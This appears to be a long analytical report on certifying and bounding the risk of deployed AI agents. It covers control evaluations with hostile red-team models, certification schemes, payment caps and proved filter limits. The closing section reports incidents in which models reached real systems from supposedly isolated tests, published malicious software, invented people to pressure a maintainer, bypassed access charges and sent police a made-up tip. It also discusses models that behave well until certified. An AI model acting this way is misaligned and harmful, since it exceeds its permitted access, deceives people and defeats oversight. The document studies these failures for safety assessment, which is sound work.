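The saving depends on the program finding most of what a good human team would find. The program in the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 was a useful attacker against a model's refusals, but in a control evaluation it would have to get past the safeguards of a particular company's system. OWASP's guide treats promises of one-click testing or complete coverage as a warning sign and calls for people to verify the most serious findings.

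Kaur's formula for a failed campaign can show how much less evidence of safety a weaker attacker provides. Suppose a program beats 60 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by the program cuts the odds that a system is unsafe to four ninths of what they were. A failed campaign by a human team that beats 90 per cent of unsafe systems cuts them to one ninth. Three independent failed campaigns by the program would lower the odds further than one by the human team, but no number of them would reveal a weakness that the program's methods cannot find. AIUC warns that reliance on a few testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". Using several unrelated programs would help, as would measuring how often each one finds faults that the testers have planted.

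The case for automation is strongest for retests. According to Help Net Security's account of OWASP's guide, serious vendors should connect their tests to the system that releases the operator's software, so that known attacks run again after each change. These retests would catch updates that reopen old weaknesses, with almost no extra expert time.

### Simulation before launch

Another way to save expert time is to generate the tests from a description of the agent's job. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, start from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts and rules, and define the agent's operating envelope as

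E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩.

The symbols mean the following:

- Π is the set of actions the agent may take.
- Σ is the set of subjects it may reason about.
- Φ is the set of safety conditions that must always hold.
- Γ is the set of regulations that apply to its decisions.
- Λ is its level of autonomy, from making suggestions to acting alone.

For a compliance agent at a finance company, Π might include reporting a suspicious transaction but not approving a loan. For each regulation, a program then writes at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule correctly and one in which it should detect a violation. If the rule has a threshold, such as the $10,000 at which American banks must report cash transactions, the program adds cases just above and just below it. For each permitted action, it writes adversarial cases, such as attempts to make the agent exceed its authority. An agent that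 passes receives a certificate tied to that version of the agent and that envelope.

Simulation can find faults that no test of the model would reveal. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers for money laundering, without letting it affect real decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list before the simulation exposed a faulty setting that removed the accents from Vietnamese names.

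Their larger experiment was less encouraging. They generated 1,800 scenarios for four industries and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios based on the ontology covered 48.3 per cent of the requirements, against 33.1 per cent for a common method that invents different types of user. The ontology's advantage over simply asking a model for test cases was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is unclear whether an ontology is worth the effort of writing. Coverage also measures only which requirements the tests address, not how safely an agent will behave.

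The method assumes that the simulated tools behave like the real ones and that the written rules include the harms that matter. It could save a lot of work if many operators in one industry shared an ontology. But the adversarial cases mainly concern manipulation by other people and agents that overstep their role. To turn the simulation into a control evaluation, testers would have to put a hostile model in it and let the model look for harms that nobody had written down.

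### Grouping deployments by permissions

If evaluators could sort the 5,000 deployments into 50 groups and test one member of each, they would need only 2,000 hours, or just over one person-year. This could be justified if the members of each group were so similar that a result for one held for all. The harness experiments are a reason for caution, because they suggest that a list of permissions may not capture the differences that affect the result.

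A better justification is to test the most exposed member of each group. Suppose deployment B has every permission that deployment A has, and perhaps more, while everything else about them is the same. Any sequence of actions that a hostile model could take in A is then also possible in B. If risk means the success rate of the best possible attack,

permissions(A) ⊆ permissions(B) implies risk(M, A) ≤ risk(M, B).

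A low risk in B would then show that A's risk is also low, without another test. The logic is sound, but "everything else" includes the monitor, staff, data and amounts of money involved. Two companies may give their payment assistants identical permissions, but one reads every alarm and the other reads none. A real red team might also miss a weakness in the more complicated system that it would have found in the simpler one.

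Grouping deployments by every relevant difference soon produces too many groups to save work. Ten on-or-off permissions give 1,024 combinations, and three levels of oversight raise that to 3,072. In a broad group, the most exposed member is the most likely to fail, but its failure doesn't show whether the more careful operators' systems would fail too. Evaluators could at least check their groups by testing a few random members of each and splitting any group whose results vary widely.

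### AIUC-1 and its incentives

AIUC already sells something close to a test of an individual deployment. It launched its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and effects on society, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by the security executive Lenny Zeltser.

A client first agrees with the auditor and AIUC on what to assess. AIUC then helps the client fix any gaps and runs the technical tests before the audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to do these audits, says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. Sensiba, another auditor, says auditors must also review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Clients must renew the certificate every year, and tests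 continue at least quarterly, according to a consultancy's listing on AWS.

The certificate applies to "a specific AI system or product", according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*. Alpharun sells an AI sales-coaching platform to companies in insurance, finance and healthcare. Each company will have its own data and staff, which again raises the question of whether results transfer, this time from the vendor to its customers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools, data and setting. He advises buyers to check that the certificate covers what they use, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

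AIUC accepts much of this. It told the Financial Stability Board that a vendor's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has configured the product properly. It also distinguishes certification, which shows that a system meets stated criteria, from an assessment of whether the safeguards work in one deployment.

Public descriptions of the tests mention invented facts, planted instructions, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists deception among the outputs that third parties must test for at least every three months, but this is a propensity test rather than a control evaluation. None of these descriptions mentions a red team playing a model that works against its operator, so a certificate may not cover this threat.

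The main objection to AIUC-1 is that one company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The company also accredits the auditors, and each vendor chooses which one to hire, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

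AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would cost them money. Chief executive Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that better terms for certified systems would encourage safety, as car insurers do by rewarding airbags. He thinks regulation is hard to get right and notes that AI companies are already retreating from voluntary commitments. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and does not advise its clients.

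The insurance argument is persuasive for common losses. If certified agents keep paying improper refunds, the claims will soon show that the tests are too easy. The argument is weaker for a model that behaves well for years while it waits for an opportunity, because fees and premiums would arrive long before any claim. It also depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If another insurer paid the claims and AIUC earned a commission, a disaster would cost AIUC much less. Still, a company that insures many agents built on one model has more to lose from a shared fault than any single operator does, so it has more reason to look for one.

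### The BSI and CREST schemes

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which also carries out audits for AIUC-1, announced three AI assessments of its own on 14 October 2026. One of them tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and summarising tools. This assessment includes the effects of the client's own data, instructions and safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. It therefore reflects a real deployment more closely than a test of the model alone.

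The client receives an independent report on the results. The certificate BSI announced the same day belongs to a separate assessment of how a company manages a product's risks. Neither Biometric Update nor BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* specifies how long the results remain valid, and a change of instructions could outdate them the next day.

The tests can measure whether answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of abuse, and whether summaries are good. A hostile model could do well on all of these, because giving good answers is the best way to keep its access. Neither description suggests that BSI tests for such a model.

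BSI has less to gain from a lenient result than a company that also sells insurance, but its clients still pay for the assessment. BSI responds that it is an independent third party with an established reputation. Three outside bodies have accredited it to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. That accreditation is for a different service, but it means that outsiders check part of BSI's work.

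CREST, a non-profit body for the cybersecurity industry, approves testing firms instead of the AI systems they test. Its Security Testing of AI standard, launched on 25 August 2026, sets requirements for firms' expertise, methods, tools, quality checks and the evidence behind their conclusions. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that firms must test the whole system, including instructions, memory, tools and anything the AI's output affects. They must also hold CREST's accreditation for ordinary penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems, or apply for it at the same time.

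An operator that hires an accredited firm knows more about the firm but still has no certificate for its deployment. Neither Tarre nor Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* says how long accreditation lasts. The threats Compare the Cloud names, such as planted instructions and manipulation of the material an agent retrieves, come from outsiders. A firm could meet a requirement to test the whole system without treating the model as the attacker.

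CREST developed the standard with the industry it accredits, which might tempt it to set requirements that most members can meet. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, says members asked for the standard because their clients wanted proof of competence, and that offering to test AI systems is different from showing that you can do it well. CREST could make that proof much stronger by giving applicants a mix of acceptable systems and systems with planted faults, and publishing the two success rates that Kaur's formula needs.

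A project at the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) may come closer to the threat that control evaluations address. In August 2026 the Alliance announced that it would write auditable controls for catastrophic AI risks and test them in pilot audits of real organisations. A requirement to test safeguards against the operator's own model would fit well among those controls, but the auditors would need a developer willing to supply a model that attacks the safeguards.

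## Worst-case limits set by permissions and filters

The result of any test depends on how good the red team was and how closely the test resembles the real setting. A worst-case bound is a limit on harm that holds whatever the model does, as long as the stated assumptions about its surroundings are true. If a payment assistant cannot send more than a certain sum, its operator can calculate the largest possible loss without knowing how clever or hostile the model is.

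### Testing the most dangerous setting

One kind of bound still starts from a control evaluation. The developer tests its model in the most dangerous setting it can find. If the safeguards hold there, the developer infers that they would also hold in less dangerous settings.

This extends the argument for testing the most exposed member of a group from permissions to everything else that matters, such as the assets within reach and the quality of the monitoring. It works only if the tested deployment is at least as risky as the others in every respect, so that they all rank below it. But most pairs of deployments differ in several ways at once, as the developer's tested coding agent and a typical payment assistant might:

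| | Tested coding agent | Payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Full command line | Reading invoices and making payments |
| Assets within reach | A code repository | The company's bank account |
| Material from strangers | None | Every supplier's invoices |
| Response to an alarm | Within minutes | The next working day |

The coding agent is riskier in its actions and the payment assistant in everything else. Since neither is at least as risky as the other in every respect, a good result for the coding agent implies nothing about the payment assistant. Most pairs of deployments are probably like this. If deployments differed in five independent features, with no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen deployments was riskier than the other on all five would be only 1 in 16.

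The developer has to choose a test setting in which the safeguards can withstand the red team, and the result covers only the deployments that rank below that setting. An artificial setting with a command line, a dummy bank account, material from strangers and nobody watching would rank above every real deployment. But a red team would almost certainly succeed there, and that failure would not show whether the safeguards work in easier settings.

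Measured risk may also fail to follow the expected order, as the reversals between harnesses showed. A list of permissions can miss what an agent can do through other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries co-wrote, describes a procurement agent whose outputs other agents come to trust. Similarly, an agent that can't make payments could cause one by misinforming an agent that can, even though its permissions would make it look like the safer of the two.

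### Capping losses

Permissions can also limit harm directly, without any test of the model. Suppose each of the 3,000 payment assistants in the invented case can pay at most 500 euros at a time and make at most 20 payments a day. Most of its 2,000 daily tasks, such as matching invoices to orders, move no money. The most that one assistant can lose in a day is

500 × 20 = 10,000 euros.

If all 3,000 deployments fail together, they can lose 30 million euros a day. Neither figure depends on the model's intentions, the red team's skill or whether failures are independent.

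A test result could imply a much lower figure. Together, the assistants can make 60,000 payments a day. At the developer's upper limit of 3 successes in 10,000 attempts, a model that attacked every time would misdirect 18 payments a day on average, worth at most 9,000 euros. Unlike the 30 million, this figure assumes that a result for coding agents carries over to payments.

The cap limits each operator's loss per day, but the total loss depends on how soon someone notices. After 30 days, one operator could have lost 300,000 euros, and all 3,000 operators together could have lost 900 million. A certificate would therefore have to state how often a person checks the payments, unless the operator also caps total spending between checks.

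For the cap to hold whatever the model does, several things must be true of the software around it:

- The model must not hold the credentials for the account. In the design that *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes, the model can only suggest a payment. A separate program holds the credentials and checks each suggestion against a signed authorisation with a maximum cost.
- Restarting the agent must not reset the count. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) concerns budgets for computing rather than money, but its solution would work here too. The system keeps a permanent record, so a retry, a restart or a change of the agent's identity does not create a new allowance.
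- Helpers must share one allowance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that, under its rules, no helper can reach more than the agent that started it. But ten helpers that could each spend 10,000 euros could still spend 100,000 between them, unless their payments count towards one total.
- The agent must not be able to raise its own limit.

These apply least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access its task requires. The principle is central to the joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, to check its authority at every request, and to require human approval for actions that have a large effect or are hard to reverse. In a follow-up on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended limiting permissions and starting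 with lower-risk uses.

In the agencies' procurement example, a company gives its agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then approve payments and alter contracts without setting off an alarm. If payments were capped, the attacker could still approve them, but the company would know the most it could lose through payments, though not through altered contracts.

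### Agents with no natural limit

No comparable figure exists for the 500 general assistants with access to email, files and a command line. A cap on payments works because each payment has a known size and the sizes can be added up. One email could contain a company's entire customer list, so a limit of 20 emails a day does little to limit the harm. The harm from a single command varies just as widely. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* mentions an agent that wiped the production database of PocketOS, a start-up, in nine seconds.

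*Bounded Agents* proposes giving every resource a weight between 0 and 1 for the harm its misuse could do. An agent could use a resource only if the weight fitted within its remaining budget. The arithmetic is as sound as it is for payments, but the weights are judgements. If a company gives its customer list a weight of 0.1 when losing the list would close the business, staying within the budget offers little protection.

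An operator could instead limit what the agent can reach. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested barriers, starting with a sandbox around the program and adding restrictions on files, networks, request rates and spending. If the barriers hold, the worst outcome is the loss or misuse of whatever is inside them. However, Anthropic's deliberately weakened sandbox often failed to contain Mythos 5.

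### A proved limit for a filtered agent

A filter can check more than amounts and counts. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) put a filter between an agent and its environment and prove a limit on the chance of irreversible harm during a task. The limit holds for every model behind the filter.

An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts about the agent's situation, such as whether it has write access and whether it has confirmation for a change. Each combination of answers is a state, so four facts give up to 16 states. In the unsafe states, irreversible harm has already happened. For each state s, the filter has a list D(s) of permitted actions, which always includes stopping and handing over to a person.

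Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let V(k, s) be the highest chance of reaching an unsafe state within k more steps that any model could achieve using permitted actions. With no steps left, V is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other. For longer tasks,

V(k, s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(k − 1, s′),

where the sum covers every state s′ that could come next. V stays at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 once the agent has stopped. The formula assumes that the model always picks the permitted action with the highest chance of eventual harm, as a hostile model with perfect knowledge of its environment would.

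Suppose a payment assistant has two ordinary states. In state A, a person has verified the supplier's bank details. In state B, someone has edited them since that check. Editing the details moves the assistant from A to B. Paying is harmless in A, but a payment in B goes to the wrong account with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves the assistant in B.

| Steps left | V in state A | V in state B |
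|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.488 |

With two steps left, state A is no longer safe, because the model can edit the details and then pay. If the filter forbids payments in B, V falls to 0 in both states. The assistant can still edit details, and can pay again once a person has verified them.

### Estimating the probabilities from logs

Nobody knows P exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate it from logs of an agent's ordinary work. For each pair of a state and an action, they build a set C(s, a) of all the probability distributions that are still plausible given the logs. They then use the worst distribution in each set:

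W(k, s) = max over a in D(s), and over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) × W(k − 1, s′).

W is the risk limit stated in the certificate. At a chosen confidence level, such as 95 per cent, the true risk is no higher than W for any model that the filter restricts to permitted actions.

An agent's next action depends on what has happened so far, so the number of times it tries each action depends on the results. To avoid this bias, Baheri and Wei fix the number of observations for each pair before they look at the logs, and discard any extra ones. If the logs contain too few observations of a pair, the researchers allow every listed outcome to have any probability. The filter will then usually have to forbid the action if it could lead to harm. The logs therefore need to cover normal work, but they don't have to contain any failures.

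The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The listed facts are sufficient. Given the current state and action, nothing else in the agent's history affects what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there.
- The agent can always stop safely, unless it has already caused harm.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model takes it.

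The engineer must also list every possible outcome of each action. Extra outcomes only loosen the limit, but a missing one invalidates it.

The assumption about the environment is harder to meet when the environment includes people. A file system handles a delete command the same way whichever model sends it, but a reviewer may approve a request from a persuasive model and refuse the same request from a less persuasive one. Baheri and Wei require the description of an action to include every detail that affects the result. For an email to a reviewer, the description might have to include the whole text.

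Logs alone also give rather loose limits. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the certificate covers 200 such pairs of state and action. After 1,000 harmless observations of one pair, the method's upper limit on the chance of harm the next time is still 6.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 4.5 trillion observations, or about 8 million with a method designed for outcomes that never appear in the logs. A very low limit therefore has to come mostly from forbidding actions that could cause harm and from engineers' knowledge that the remaining actions cannot cause it.

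### Seven controllers behind one filter

Baheri and Wei first tried the method on a simulated grid where they knew the true probabilities. Without a filter, the worst possible controller (the model or program that chooses the actions) almost always reached an unsafe square. With a filter built from 12,000 logged runs, the certified limit was 7.2 per cent and the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. They repeated this with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was within the certified limit every time.

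They then simulated a file system in which the agent had to make an authorised change to protected files. They built the filter from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never took a harmful route, then used it to filter the actions of seven controllers. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small open Qwen2.5 models, each at two randomness settings. Each controller did 150 runs, 39 of which included planted instructions to cause harm.

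Without the filter, each controller caused unsafe outcomes in between 0 and 84.7 per cent of its runs. With the filter, the controllers caused none in 1,050 runs in total. That result alone puts the average rate below about 0.29 per cent and each controller's rate below 2 per cent. The proof is stronger evidence because it also covers untested models.

A simpler filter, built from the same logs without the extra caution, treated the observed frequencies as exact. It assigned zero probability to harmful outcomes that had never occurred, and so certified zero risk. A simulated adversary then caused harm in every trial.

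This environment had only four facts and six actions, and the researchers designed its hazards themselves. An engineer describing a company's email system would have far more facts and actions to list and would not know all the hazards in advance.

### One certificate for each environment

Baheri and Wei conclude that the certificate applies to the interface rather than the model, so an operator can replace the model without a new certificate if the environment, interface, permissions, listed facts and definition of harm stay the same. This would remove one of the largest burdens of red-teaming, repeating 5,000 tests whenever the developer releases a new model.

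For the same reason, a certificate for one operator's environment does not cover another's. Each of the 5,000 operators needs its own filter and evidence, and has to redo the work after changing its tools. Collecting the logs would be quick, since an assistant with 2,000 tasks a day completes 4,000 in two days. The logs could also come from an older model, because the method assumes that the environment responds the same way to every model. Choosing the right facts would probably take much longer. Operators of the same product might share some of that work. Baheri and Wei suggest that future research could pool logs from agents that share an environment.

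With 5,000 certificates at 95 per cent confidence each, up to 250 could be wrong on average. In the example with 200 pairs, only about twice as many observations per pair would be needed for 95 per cent confidence that all 5,000 certificates are right.

### Contracts between layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single safeguard can be enough, because the information needed to judge an action arrives at different stages. They propose three layers and illustrate them with a robot in a care home:

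- The user layer checks the plan against the instructions and rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a visit during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks that conditions are among those the designers certified. It would block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the robot as it moves, and stops it if someone steps into the corridor.

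Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract. If its assumption is true, its guarantee holds with a stated probability, and that guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

Pr(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

even if failures are not independent. Three layers at 99.9 per cent each give at least 99.7 per cent. An operator with 2,000 tasks a day could still expect up to six failures a day.

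Evaluators can get an exact figure by multiplying the chance that the first guarantee holds by the chance that the second holds given the first, and by the chance that the third holds given both. Bensalem and colleagues also offer a lower limit that adds back the chance of each pair of layers failing together. As printed, this limit is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. If the layers failed only together, and did so in 10 per cent of cases, the formula would give a 100 per cent chance of safety when the true chance is 90 per cent.

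Contracts would clarify what the developer has to show and what it leaves to the operator. But the probabilities depend on the model, so evaluators must re-estimate them from new records whenever the model changes. These records are also weak evidence about a hostile model, which could behave well until it is certified, as in Singh's theorem.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, which rules out the usual statistical methods. Conditions drift after certification, and layers that rely on the same model may fail together. The framework covers only single agents and does not address how much useful work they could still do.

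### Limits for a single prompt

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study a much narrower quantity, the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the possible answers form a tree whose branches have known probabilities. Their program searches the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability cannot be lower than this total, no matter how much of the tree is left unsearched.

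The tree search proves a lower limit on the probability of harm, but a certificate needs an upper limit. For that, Nazeri and colleagues rely on ordinary sampling, which has the same weakness as any clean test. In one experiment with Microsoft's Phi-4, the budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only about a dozen sampled answers. None was harmful, which gave an upper limit of 26.4 per cent. The tree search proved a lower limit of about 2 in 100 trillion, and the true probability could be anywhere between the two.

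A lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer can still disprove a certificate. When the researchers asked a small Llama model about robbing a bank, the search proved that this chance was at least 1.3 in a million at one randomness setting. A certificate with a maximum of one in a million for that prompt and setting would be false.

The experiments used small open models, and in most of them an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to whole distributions of prompts. Even then, the method would cover only what a model writes, not what happens when a harness acts on that text.

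### Harms that no listed fact captures

A cap limits how much money the payment assistant can send. But if the assistant gives the accountant a misleading summary, she may pay a false invoice herself, from an account with no cap.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) found a similar gap in a multi-agent system. The researchers blocked actions outside an agent's assigned scope, but the agent could still misreport how serious its own incident was, because reporting was part of its job. The misreporting occasionally hindered another agent. The researchers warn against treating a zero rate of forbidden actions as full protection.

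Baheri and Wei's certificate covers only harms that the listed facts can describe. Even for those harms, the limit may not hold if what happens next depends on a fact the filter does not record. They tested for such gaps by checking whether the next state still depended on the previous state once the current state and action were known. When they deleted the fact that recorded confirmation, four of the seven pairs they could test failed. With the full list, none of the 15 pairs failed. They stress that passing this test cannot prove a list complete.

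An engineer can instead allow for some dependence on history. If history can change the probabilities by at most η, measured as the sum of the changes across all outcomes, the limit for a task of T steps rises by at most Tη/2. With ten steps and an η of 0.01, that adds up to 5 percentage points, which is far too much to certify a limit of one in a million.

### Small harms at thousands of operators

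Each operator sets its cap by what it alone can afford to lose, but all 3,000 together could lose 30 million euros a day. Because they all run the same model, the same fault could affect them all, so that total is a realistic concern for an insurer or a regulator. Limiting the total to one million euros a day would mean lowering each assistant's daily limit to about 333 euros, which is less than the current maximum for a single payment.

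Losses can also add up without anyone noticing. If every assistant overpaid by one euro on each of its 20 daily payments, an operator would lose 20 euros a day and might never investigate. Across 3,000 operators, the loss would be 60,000 euros a day, or almost 22 million a year.

Limits on probability add up in the same way. Baheri and Wei capped their file-system filter's risk at 5 per cent per task, although the filter they obtained had a certified risk of zero to two decimal places. That limit would permit 500,000 unsafe outcomes a day across ten million daily tasks.

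### Faulty filters

All these limits depend on software that enforces them and on operators who set it up correctly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a system may check an agent's permission once, at start-up, and keep relying on the answer after it is out of date. Lists of permitted tools and commands can also be incomplete or old. If one operator in a hundred set its cap incorrectly, 30 of the 3,000 payment assistants would have no known limit, and the 30 million figure would be wrong.

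A filter is easier to check than a model. It can be a short program that engineers read line by line and test on every combination of a few inputs. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that controls agents' permissions and includes a tool that finds, before deployment, rules that allow too much or too little. With the system in place, attacks succeeded less often against every model on both benchmarks. These attacks came from outsiders rather than from the model itself, so an operator that relies on a filter could ask a red team to test it against a hostile model.

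If thousands of operators bought the same filter, they could share the cost of a very thorough inspection. But one fault that the inspection missed could remove the limit at all of them. A separate cap at the bank, enforced by different software, would provide some protection.

### Lost usefulness

A filter that permits only stopping meets any limit but prevents any work. Baheri and Wei's procedure starts by permitting everything and removes one action at a time, giving priority to removals that reduce risk a lot and interfere little with the task. On the grid, the finished filter forbade 50.5 per cent of the available state-action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5 per cent if the method could have used all the logged data.

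The file-system filter forbade only 4.2 per cent of pairs, and the scripted agent still succeeded in 99 per cent of runs. One of the Qwen models succeeded more often with the filter, in 38.7 per cent of runs compared with 3.3 per cent without it. When the filter blocked its request, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

A payment cap means a person has to handle any invoice for more than 500 euros and any payment after the first 20 each day. The agencies accept this kind of inefficiency. They advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

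An operator with mostly small invoices would lose little. Operators of the 500 general assistants would lose much more, because they gave the assistants broad access for work that nobody could list in advance. An operator could let such an assistant draft emails for a person to send, and run commands only on copies of files. This would greatly reduce the possible harm, but staff would have to do much of the work the assistant was meant to take over.

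## What incidents and monitoring of deployed agents show

A worst-case limit depends on how accurately the operator understands the agent's environment. For example, a limit that assumes the agent cannot reach the internet is invalid if it can. In 2026 several organisations found mistakes of this kind in test environments that they or their contractors had built.

### Tests with an open internet connection

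On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

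These were tests of hacking ability, not control evaluations. In each test, the model was given a fictional target to break into and told it had no internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, and neither company noticed. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

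In September Anthropic revised this account after finding a fourth incident, from January, in records its first review had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. It now says it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had seen considerable evidence that the network was real. When researchers replayed parts of its run and strengthened that evidence, the model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes this to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards finishing the task, though it still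 thinks properly isolated environments would have prevented all four incidents.

For certification, the open connection matters as much as the models' conduct. On paper, the tested configuration had no internet access, but in reality it did. If Anthropic had run a control evaluation in these environments, it might have credited a clean result to network isolation that did not exist. Anthropic ran these tests regularly before releasing models, yet the earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Few operators are likely to inspect their agents' surroundings more closely than Anthropic did.

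Google and Meta have also disclosed cases. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a Google model breached three companies in May, and Google took about four months to confirm it.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had arranged for the developers' filters against hacking to be off.

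| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that none of the runs caused real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

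AISI knew about the connection but had wrongly assumed that agents would use it only to fetch tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A certificate could become outdated in the same way, without any change to the operator's software.

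Agents misbehaved in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but this is a poor estimate of how often they misbehave elsewhere. The filters were off, the task was hard, and the instructions did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 44 clean runs from the five other models are also weak evidence. Even if those models are treated as one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7 per cent on their rate of misbehaviour.

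### A case from a researcher's own work

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) extends the search beyond hacking tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case from ordinary work inside the company, in which a researcher was using Mythos 5 when the model got round a state agency's charge for access to a database of public records. This case is closer to an operator's deployment than any of the tests, though the user still worked for the developer.

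In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police's spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it.

Anthropic says that the cases in this report had minimal real-world impact. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also tested new blocking tools, which stopped every reported case, but this is weak evidence that they would stop new ones.

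### No count of trouble-free deployments

One incident proves that a failure can happen. To estimate how often it happens, we would also need to know how many deployments ran without trouble, and nobody publishes that number.

The same sort of event can look negligible or alarming depending on the denominator. TechRadar's article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. The operators in the invented case would run about 900 million tasks over three months, so 30 incidents would be a rate of one in 30 million. AISI's figure is one in 12, but neither figure is an estimate of the risk from a payment assistant.

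The number of incidents is uncertain as well. The Mitiga co-founder's tally is over 80, more than twice the number of disclosed accounts. Organisations also count different things, so AISI's findings could be recorded as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Part of the rise in reported cases since July must come from developers looking harder, because Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure.

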